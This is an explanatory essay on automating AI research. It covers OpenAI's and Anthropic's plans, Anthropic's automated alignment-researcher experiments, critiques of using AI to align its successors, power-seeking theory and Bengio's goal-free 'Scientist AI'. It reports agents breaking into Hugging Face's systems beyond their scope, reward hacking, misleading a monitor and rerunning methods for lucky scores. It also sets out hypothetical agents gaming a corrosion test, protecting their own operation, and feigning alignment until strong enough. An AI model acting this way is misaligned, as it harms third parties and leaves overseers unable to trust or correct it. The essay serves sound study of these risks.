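Fujimura's agent could write a paper with no research help, but a person still chose the area. OpenAI wants to automate much more of the research loop while keeping people in charge. It made its case on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration*, a post setting out its plans for an automated researcher, and *An Alien Mind*, an essay by Pachocki. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a similar position. Its *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety work has to keep pace. Google DeepMind is close to this position in practice. It already uses AlphaEvolve to help design Google's AI chips, and like OpenAI and Anthropic it has a voluntary safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework.

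The idea predates current systems. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described a new OpenAI team that aimed to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. The team planned to build an AI that could do much of the alignment research. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Its deadline was less than a year before the target date for the automated researcher.

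No one making this case claims to have solved safety. OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that alignment may not keep pace with capabilities. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

### Four premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated research would bring large benefits.
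2. AI research is heading towards automation anyway, because that is where scaling leads.
3. An automated researcher can also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI.
4. People can keep the choice of priorities while machines do more of the work.

OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced intelligence cheaper, and Pachocki hopes it will bring new therapies and material abundance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that he moved to AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. These are good reasons to build systems that do science, but they don't require systems that improve AI. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but that this isn't a priority because automated alignment research and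 recursive self-improvement seem more urgent. OpenAI's case therefore rests mostly on alignment and defence.

Pachocki regards most advances in algorithms as discoveries that researchers made on the way to larger computers. He sees automated research as a more dramatic way to turn computing power into intelligence, and thinks a lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to pursue it. He says he isn't recommending that the whole field greatly accelerate deep learning research. These positions are consistent, but every other lab can reason the same way, and if they do, the field will accelerate whether or not anyone recommends it.

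Pachocki calls the need for defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best of them to secure critical systems first. He expects that AI will later guard against rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. But an AI with enough access to do this would be dangerous if it were misaligned, so the argument depends on progress in alignment.

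The premise about priorities fits OpenAI today better than the plan. High-level planning is still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produce. Pretraining researchers on GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model, credited people with all the core ideas they named. By November this had begun to change. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some complained that agents lack research taste, while one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

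A laboratory could lose its lead in ideas and still choose its own priorities, as a funding body does. But *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the system planned for 2028 as one that could set its own research questions. If that is right, people would be supervising choices they now make themselves, which is a harder job. How hard depends on what the system is trying to do.

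### Goal alignment and value alignment

Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes knowing whose instructions take precedence and trying to understand what people want. Value alignment is whether the AI holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its objectives are unclear or conflicting, or its situation is unfamiliar or hostile. The catalyst agent that takes another team's computers is pursuing its goal but fails at value alignment.

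Pachocki acknowledges that the boundary can blur, because an agent that really cares about a goal has to work out the intentions and values behind it. When he talks about the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment. He wants future systems to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

A person who reviews a research agent's work every hour can correct a misunderstood goal. If the agent works alone for a week, it will meet situations that its instructions don't cover, so its supervisors depend much more on its values. Each increase in initiative therefore makes the agent's values more important, and these are harder to test than its understanding of a goal.

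Labs have two main ways to train for alignment, and Pachocki finds a weakness in each. One is to reward aligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well in typical cases but may fail in situations the training didn't cover. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their scope. The other is to build on good examples in the data a model learns from before reinforcement learning. But if developers then train the model hard enough on difficult objectives, it can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to suit the goal.

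Pachocki doubts that people will soon have a satisfactory theory of how training generalizes to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. Until then, labs have to rely on testing and monitoring, and he warns that their main monitoring tool, reading a model's chain of thought, is becoming less reliable.

### What Anthropic's agents have done

The best evidence that AI can do useful alignment research comes from Anthropic. Its first experiment, *Automated alignment researchers*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of using a weak model to teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score was the share of a performance gap that the student closed, from 0 if it only matched its teacher to 1 if it did as well as it would if taught with correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, far more than human researchers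 did, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026). The agents also found ways to reward hack, which means raising a score without doing what it is supposed to measure.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that would reduce ten failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise). For each failure, the agents worked with a small open model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

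Four agents first survey the literature. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. Each proposes a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results, so it can't invent a rationale afterwards. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, a separate evaluator scores it, and the agent tries again.

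The score for each benchmark is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training covers:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap. Each failure has three to five such benchmarks, and the agents try to raise their geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is only 43%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

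Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They tested the winning methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on larger models, and with Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Anthropic reports that the agents found methods that reduced all ten failures and closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In every case, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and Petri detected less of the target behaviour in almost every comparison. When the agents had only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. This suggests that much of the success came from people choosing several different tests for each failure.

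The methods were fairly conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. In two extra runs, a language-model judge accepted only methods it rated as novel. The winning methods became more unusual, but in the Petri audits the new winner did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

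Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours. On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people were paid $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from every result, while the people couldn't iterate on their submissions. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it even if the agents learn nothing. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. With a standard deviation of three percentage points, that would be about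 eight points. The unseen benchmark helps check for this, since its scores didn't determine the leaderboard.

Anthropic's most striking figures also need careful reading. On deception, it reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the final results of several runs, while the human figure averages all six proposals, good and bad. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

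In another test, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups of runs did about equally well. This is evidence that the agents can choose a method without an expert's suggestion. It doesn't show that they can do without human ideas, because the agents in both groups began by reading the same literature, and people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that people can define what to measure, agents can search for promising methods, and people can refine what the agents find.

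### Using a weaker model to align a stronger one

In the main experiment, a strong model improved much weaker ones, but the plan for automated alignment requires today's model to align its successor. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable on a general index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution had closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 examples. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

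That is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score directly, while the main experiment used Petri as an independent test. The score also covers only the ten chosen failures, and the unfinished model had already had some training on alignment-related data. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains from their methods survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Pachocki expects good-sounding reasoning to weaken.

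In the main experiment, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, the agent made training data that imitated the benchmarks, tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing, or both. Only one of the 39 reached the top three, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but Anthropic does not assume that future models will do the same.

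### Can an untrusted system make its successor trustworthy?

Kahn finds the argument in Pachocki's essay circular because Pachocki proposes building more powerful AI to address the dangers of powerful AI. The problem is worse for alignment research, because if people can't tell whether a system is trustworthy, it is hard to see why they should trust its work on making the next one trustworthy.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even without the more obvious danger, sabotage by a system with hidden aims. They imagine a sequence of agents in which each one helps people assess whether the next is safe. The danger is that an assessment looks convincing but is wrong.

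The argument depends on tasks that have no clear test and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty experiment shows about a much more capable model. If people train agents on such tasks using their own flawed approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make and that reviewers don't know to look for.

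Combining the evidence is another problem. Suppose ten papers each support the safety of a new model, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all mislead when it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions. In other fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but alignment researchers may discover them only after a lab has deployed a dangerous system.

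One reply is to give the agents problems whose answers people can check. Anthropic's study does this by using benchmarks to test whether a method works, so nobody has to rely on the agents' own claims. People might also divide a hard question into easier parts, or have two AIs debate it so that a judge has to settle only the decisive point. Bowkis and colleagues think this can help if the parts are easier to judge. But they object that some parts will still need difficult judgments, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are related.

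Another reply is to hand over the work gradually. People would keep the difficult judgments at first, and each agent would help to align a successor only slightly more capable than itself. This avoids the circularity if people can establish by other means that the first agent is not scheming. Even then, an undetected error can pass from one generation to the next, so small steps help only if someone can check each one.

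The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect the early steps to be manageable. He argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that the AIs most important for safety research will have intermediate capabilities, and that they don't need motives that would be safe to optimize without limit. In Pachocki's terms, fairly good goal alignment might be enough for a closely supervised assistant, even if nobody has solved value alignment. This is plausible for work like Anthropic's, where runs are short and scores are external. It becomes less reassuring as agents take over choosing the questions and interpreting the results.

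So the circularity isn't a problem where good external tests exist, and Anthropic has shown that some alignment problems have them. But capabilities research has more such problems. A lab can measure whether a model got better at coding far more easily than whether it would behave well when nobody is watching. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that the harder alignment failures may appear only in tasks lasting days, which would make each experiment slow. Automation could therefore speed up both kinds of research and still leave alignment further behind.

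### Does competition defeat supervision?

A lab that takes the time to check its agents' work carefully risks falling behind one that doesn't. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), applies this to Anthropic's strategy of setting an example of responsible practice while leading the field. He argues that to keep its lead, Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too.

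Supporters of this approach take the problem seriously. Pachocki hopes and expects that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, and he wants governments to prioritize international coordination. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models after the Hugging Face attack. In late November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei called this a substantial concession in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

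These pauses show that restraint is possible despite competition, but they were short, and each company set its own terms. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. He calls the companies' plans for using AI in safety research "nebulous". Since America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

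The disagreement is partly about how much agents can contribute to alignment research in the time available. If Anthropic's results extend to problems without ready-made benchmarks, a delay of months could be very valuable, because agents would have time for thousands of hours of safety work. If they don't, the same delay would add little more than some extra human research, and the supervised approach would require the long, coordinated slowdown that Lifland asks for.

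## The case for withholding goals and initiative

OpenAI and Anthropic are building systems that pursue research goals, and hope to make those goals the right ones. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, would rather build AI without goals. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts the world instead of acting on it. He argues that a capable AI with a goal is dangerous even when the goal looks harmless, and that people can automate much of science without one.

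### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

An agent assigned to cure a disease and an agent assigned to prove a theorem will both do better with more computing power, more time and no interruptions. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. In 2012 Nick Bostrom stated it as the instrumental convergence thesis: some things make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's shorter version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

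Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined an agent that, without any hostility toward people, turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains that he uses words like "seek" to mean only that rewards in training have led a system to act as a goal-seeker would. His argument doesn't require the system to have any experiences. He hypothesizes that instrumental goals explain why agents misbehaved in several incidents in 2026.

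The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis joins two claims, that power would help an agent reach its goals and that the agent will therefore pursue power. The first may be true without the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Even agents that do pursue power would cause a catastrophe only if they pursued it so far that humanity permanently lost control.

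### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. It uses a standard model, the Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward.

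They measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward from state s onward under the best policy. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

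Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent can never leave shutdown, so it receives that state's reward forever, and the power of shutdown is 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

An action that keeps more options open also tends to be optimal. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and can either shut down or reach any of nine other final states. If the rewards are random, each of the ten states is equally likely to be the best, so shutting down is optimal one time in ten. Turner and colleagues make the argument without assuming random rewards. They take any reward function and consider every way of swapping its rewards among the states. If the states one action can lead to include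 a copy of those another can lead to, with only the names changed, then at least as many of the swapped versions favour the first action as the second. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions.

In the theorem, the tendency to seek power comes from the layout of the environment, particularly the fact that a shut-down agent has no options left. The argument therefore doesn't rely on imagining machines with human instincts, which was the critics' reason for dismissing worries about power-seeking.

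### How far the theorem reaches

Real systems aren't optimal, and training doesn't give them goals at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) brings the theory closer to real systems by considering only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. If those rewards don't determine what the agent should do in a new situation, many of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. This result assumes that the agent learned a goal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

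One of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. In Turner's sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to reach its goals, which could be to benefit people or save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can't return. By the theorem, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland, so developers could make agents safe by telling them about it. If this seems absurd because any sensible agent would treat all those states alike, counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. Finally, an agent acts on the values it has, so what most swapped versions of those values would favour matters only if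 developers could easily have produced one of those versions instead.

The Dreamland objection is strong against the theorem as a forecast. It is weaker against the informal argument, because people will assign research goals that are easier to achieve with more computing power and time, which is clear without counting states. The outcome then depends on whether the agent gives enough weight to other things. Thorstad is fairly optimistic that it will. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario he takes from Russell. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But giving the right answer to a question is easier than acting on it during a long task after training that rewarded results.

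*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position in between. It accepts that power is a convergent goal, but notes that in many situations none of an agent's options clearly offers more power than the others, so the thesis predicts very little. The thesis is more useful when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. The argument is therefore stronger for the much more capable systems that Bengio doesn't want anyone to build than for today's research assistants.

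Punishing power-seeking whenever it appears may not eliminate it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that, because gaining power often leads to rewarded results, this training could teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is looking.

### What inventiveness adds

Suppose a company wants a coating that slows rust on steel. It gives an agent a small robotic laboratory, a budget and a score, which is how little weight a coated plate loses after 30 days in a chamber of salt mist. The designers forbid the agent to edit the results, use other teams' equipment or buy anything on a list of toxic chemicals. The agent might then:

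- design a coating that holds the rust in place, so that the plate loses no weight while it corrodes underneath;
- make one of the toxic chemicals from ingredients it is allowed to buy;
- reschedule the building's electrical maintenance, because a power cut on day 20 would ruin the test.

All of these help the score, and none breaks a rule. Rescheduling the maintenance is also a small example of an agent protecting its own continued operation. The designers could add three more rules, but those would be enough only if they had thought of everything. They can't simply make the agent less inventive, because an agent limited to methods they foresaw wouldn't find them a new coating.

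Much simpler systems have already behaved this way. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head.

A rule that lists what the agent may do and forbids everything else is safer, but it still allows far more plans than anyone will read. With 20 permitted actions, there are 3.2 million possible five-step plans. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn that steps which seem safe on their own can combine in harmful ways. They add that human guardrails cover only what people foresaw, while an agent can keep creating processes outside them.

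This is a good argument against relying on rules, but not yet for leaving out goals, because an agent that understood why the company wants the coating would avoid all three tricks. Pachocki calls this value alignment, and the labs are betting that they can achieve it before it becomes essential.

### Four separate dangers

Subgoals can bring an agent into conflict with the people who want to stop or correct it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might develop in an agent with a strong goal of self-preservation. While the agent is weaker than people, its best course is to appear aligned. It may also bargain with them, but the deal is likely to last only until the agent can win without it. Unlike a human rebel, the agent can copy itself onto as many computers as it can get.

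A cycle of self-improvement could outrun correction even if no agent ever resists. Suppose testers need 12 weeks to find a subtle defect in a model, and an automated laboratory produces a new model every four weeks. By the time the testers report, three more generations may have inherited the defect, and the earlier ones will have helped design the later ones. Faster research makes this worse unless testing speeds up too. (Whether such a cycle is already under way is a separate question.)

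An invention such as a new weapon can also be dangerous in itself, even if the system that invents it does exactly what its user asked. Bengio and colleagues admit that somebody could ask a system without goals for such an invention, so developers would still need to control who uses the system and for what.

Research power could also end up in very few hands. A company or state with thousands of AI systems doing research around the clock might out-invent its rivals without needing human scientists, who could refuse to take part. Bengio and colleagues note that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally harmed the weaker side. Alignment doesn't prevent this concentration of power if the system faithfully serves its owner, and neither does removing the system's goals.

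Withholding goals therefore mainly addresses the conflict over control. It also helps with runaway self-improvement, because a system that takes no initiative can't start the next round of improvement by itself. Addressing the other two dangers requires security, law and politics, whatever kind of AI people build.

### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

Bengio's alternative depends on separating intelligence from agency. LawZero describes agency as based on affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. It wants to limit the first two while increasing intelligence. Bengio and colleagues compare such a system to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant but can't act on the world.

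In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions with probabilities that account for how likely each theory is. Suppose the system gives two theories of a disease, A and B, a 50% chance each. An experiment with a 90% chance of a positive result under both theories wouldn't help researchers tell which is right. If another experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under A and only a 10% chance under B, a positive result would raise the probability of A to 90%. A person or a simple program could use these numbers to choose the more informative experiment, much as Adam did with yeast, and the predictor wouldn't need a goal.

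Bengio and colleagues think the system could help human scientists, check the actions of other people's agents, and help researchers design safer superintelligent systems. They also worry that its predictions can change events, as an election forecast might. To avoid this, they propose asking it for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or its answers have no effect.

### A formal case for safety

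*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which a predictor like this should have no hidden goals. The paper begins with the training data. Ordinary language models learn to imitate text written by people with goals. The Scientist AI would learn from records that distinguish direct observations, such as measurements and proofs, from claims. If an article claims that a drug works, the data records only that the article made the claim. The predictor has to estimate the probability that the drug works, which is one possible explanation of why somebody made the claim. Users can then ask whether the drug works, and not just what people say about it.

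The training must also be "consequence-invariant". It uses a fixed dataset, and developers never adjust or select a model based on what happened after people acted on its answers. If a model's forecast that a bank will fail starts a panic that makes the bank fail, the model gets no credit for being right. Without this rule, training could favour models that make their own predictions come true.

A guardrail then withholds an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. Raising that probability from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 increases the log-odds by about 0.69, and so does raising it from 1 in a million to 2 in a million. The test therefore depends mostly on how many times more likely the harm becomes.

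The paper's main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group the possible untrained predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. As a hypothetical example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

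R should be small because the harms require many coordinated mistakes. If a plan needed 20 independent false assurances of safety, each with a one in ten chance, all 20 would occur together once in 10²⁰ tries. But a neural network's mistakes are rarely independent. One learned quirk can push thousands of answers the same way, much as ten safety papers can all be wrong because they share one false assumption. The theorem includes any such effect of training in C, and Bengio and colleagues argue that C should stay small because nothing in the training rewards harm. That is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C, and most of the disagreement about hidden goals is about the size of C.

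LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. It specifies what data preparation has to achieve but provides no finished algorithm for it. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or attempts to trick the system, and it notes that a model might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

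The project now has the money for larger tests. LawZero has secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments and plans an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

### When a predictor becomes an agent

Anyone can turn a predictor into an agent with a short program. The program prompts the predictor for ten possible next steps towards a goal and the chance that each will succeed, carries out the best one, feeds the result back to the predictor, and repeats. If renting more computers raises the chance of success, an honest predictor's estimates will reflect that, and the program will rent them. This brings back instrumental subgoals even though nobody trained a goal into the model.

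Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that people can make the system an agent by asking it what to do and continuously feeding it the results of each action. They said developers would therefore need secure access, legal limits and guardrails based on the Scientist AI. The 2026 paper adds that any initiative should come from separate code that people can read and audit, and that the predictor should check each action for harm.

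This would be an improvement on an agent whose goals are somewhere in its billions of parameters. People could find the goal, read it and delete it, and a model with no stake in the outcome would do the checking. However, the paper explicitly excludes the safety of agents built on the predictor, and LawZero says it is now working on such extensions. So the formal case doesn't yet apply to a system that runs the whole research loop.

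How much withholding initiative from AI would slow science depends on how much of science needs a closed loop. AlphaFold 2 only makes predictions, and it has been very useful to biologists. But AlphaEvolve got its results from thousands of rounds of proposing, testing and revising, and it would be far slower if a person had to approve every round. LawZero's approach seems best suited to fields where experiments are already slow.

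### Improving AI together with people

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers from Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, suggest withholding full autonomy in self-improvement. They would have developers build AI specifically to do research with people, and they don't object to agents or to rapid progress.

Weston and Foerster call their proposal "co-improvement" because the collaboration should make the human researchers better as well as the AI. In practice, it means creating benchmarks for research collaboration and training models to do well on them, as developers already do for coding. The work that people and AI share would include finding problems, building benchmarks, proposing methods, designing and running experiments, and analysing errors. They would also work together on safety methods and on the values they want AI to follow.

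They argue that this would be faster than full automation because people and AI are currently good at different things. They expect strong AI collaborators to help find the next breakthroughs sooner than past ones, which took a lot of human effort and many dead ends. They think it would also be safer, because people could steer at every step. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might settle on a version of the goal that ignores human needs.

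The paper argues for co-improvement but doesn't test it against full automation. Some evidence from OpenAI supports the claim about complementary skills for now, since most of its researchers still credited people with the ideas. Anthropic's alignment agents did about equally well with and without a human idea to start from, which is evidence against the claim, at least on problems with a clear score. If people eventually contribute little, keeping them involved will slow the work, and speed will become a reason against co-improvement just when the safety argument for it matters most.

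Weston and Foerster also expect the process to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, and they hope that people will have guided it well by then. Co-improvement is therefore a plan for the period before that point. It includes little about keeping control afterwards, beyond a hope that people will remain a necessary part of all decisions.

### Drawing a line at full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face, want developers to stop at a particular level of autonomy. They rank systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls:

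| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything about how it runs |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | What each path does |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | Which tools exist |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and whether to continue | Which functions the steps can use |
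| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, if no limits hold |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" reviews research, product marketing and industry surveys, and examines how increasing autonomy affects 14 values. More autonomy can make a system more helpful and efficient, but it also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. The paper finds no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. It recommends that developers adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable ways for people to override an agent, and find methods to verify that it stays within its limits.

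The paper's definition of a fully autonomous system is hard to apply because its table and its text differ. The table puts any system that writes and runs new code at the top level, which would include AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the written definition adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", and both of those systems run under evaluation rules they can't change. The useful distinction is whether an agent can escape its constraints. An agent that finds a flaw in them may become fully autonomous without anyone having decided to build such a system.

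Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm from 1980 to argue for human control. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The incident shows the value of independent evidence as much as the value of human control, because an officer who could see only the faulty display might have believed it.

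Some researchers hope that artificial general intelligence will solve problems such as hunger and climate change, and one view holds that it would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that if anyone builds it, people should still keep some control over it.

### Would agents win anyway?

A laboratory that withholds goals and initiative has to compete with laboratories that don't. Bengio and colleagues agree that this is a serious problem, and write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI, which only global coordination can solve. They hope coordination will become easier once there is a safe way to get many of the benefits of autonomous AI, because governments won't have to choose between safety and new medicines.

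The Scientist AI proposal doesn't require everyone to give up agents at once. A laboratory could keep its agents and use the Scientist AI to block their dangerous actions, which makes the proposal much easier to adopt. But Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. Until that training happens, the guardrail may be least effective against the most capable agents, which need it most.

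Besides proposing better technology, Bengio calls on companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). Without such a slowdown, the most likely customers for a Scientist AI are the companies already building agents, and they would use it to give those agents more freedom.

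## The case that present systems are not innovators

Bengio wants to keep goals out of AI because he expects capable agents to achieve a great deal. Sceptics think both he and the AI companies overrate present systems. Few deny that AI is useful in science, but they doubt that it originates discoveries. Their reasons concern how developers build the agents, how science assigns credit, and whether a model that learned from existing text can form a new concept.

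### Built to assist

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model agents are capable "co-scientists", which do part of the work while people still specify the problem, run the instruments, carry out the experiments or interpret the results. Bisht and colleagues limit the argument to the natural sciences and don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where a proof assistant checks a result within seconds. Their main example is the search for better solid electrolytes, the materials that carry ions inside a solid-state battery. A computer takes hours to estimate whether a candidate is stable, and chemists may need months to try to make it.

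The case begins with the choice of problem. A program that generates new materials can optimise whatever property its user names, but chemists must first decide whether batteries most need better conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture. Bisht and colleagues worry that AI pushes this decision towards whatever is easy to measure. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports a similar bias in The AI Scientist-v2, which generated 1,000 research ideas from a prompt that included the best published scores. When the system named a benchmark, it tended to pick one on which existing methods already scored highly, probably because that benchmark was easier. Its choices were more balanced when the prompt left out the published scores, so a change of prompt can apparently reduce the bias.

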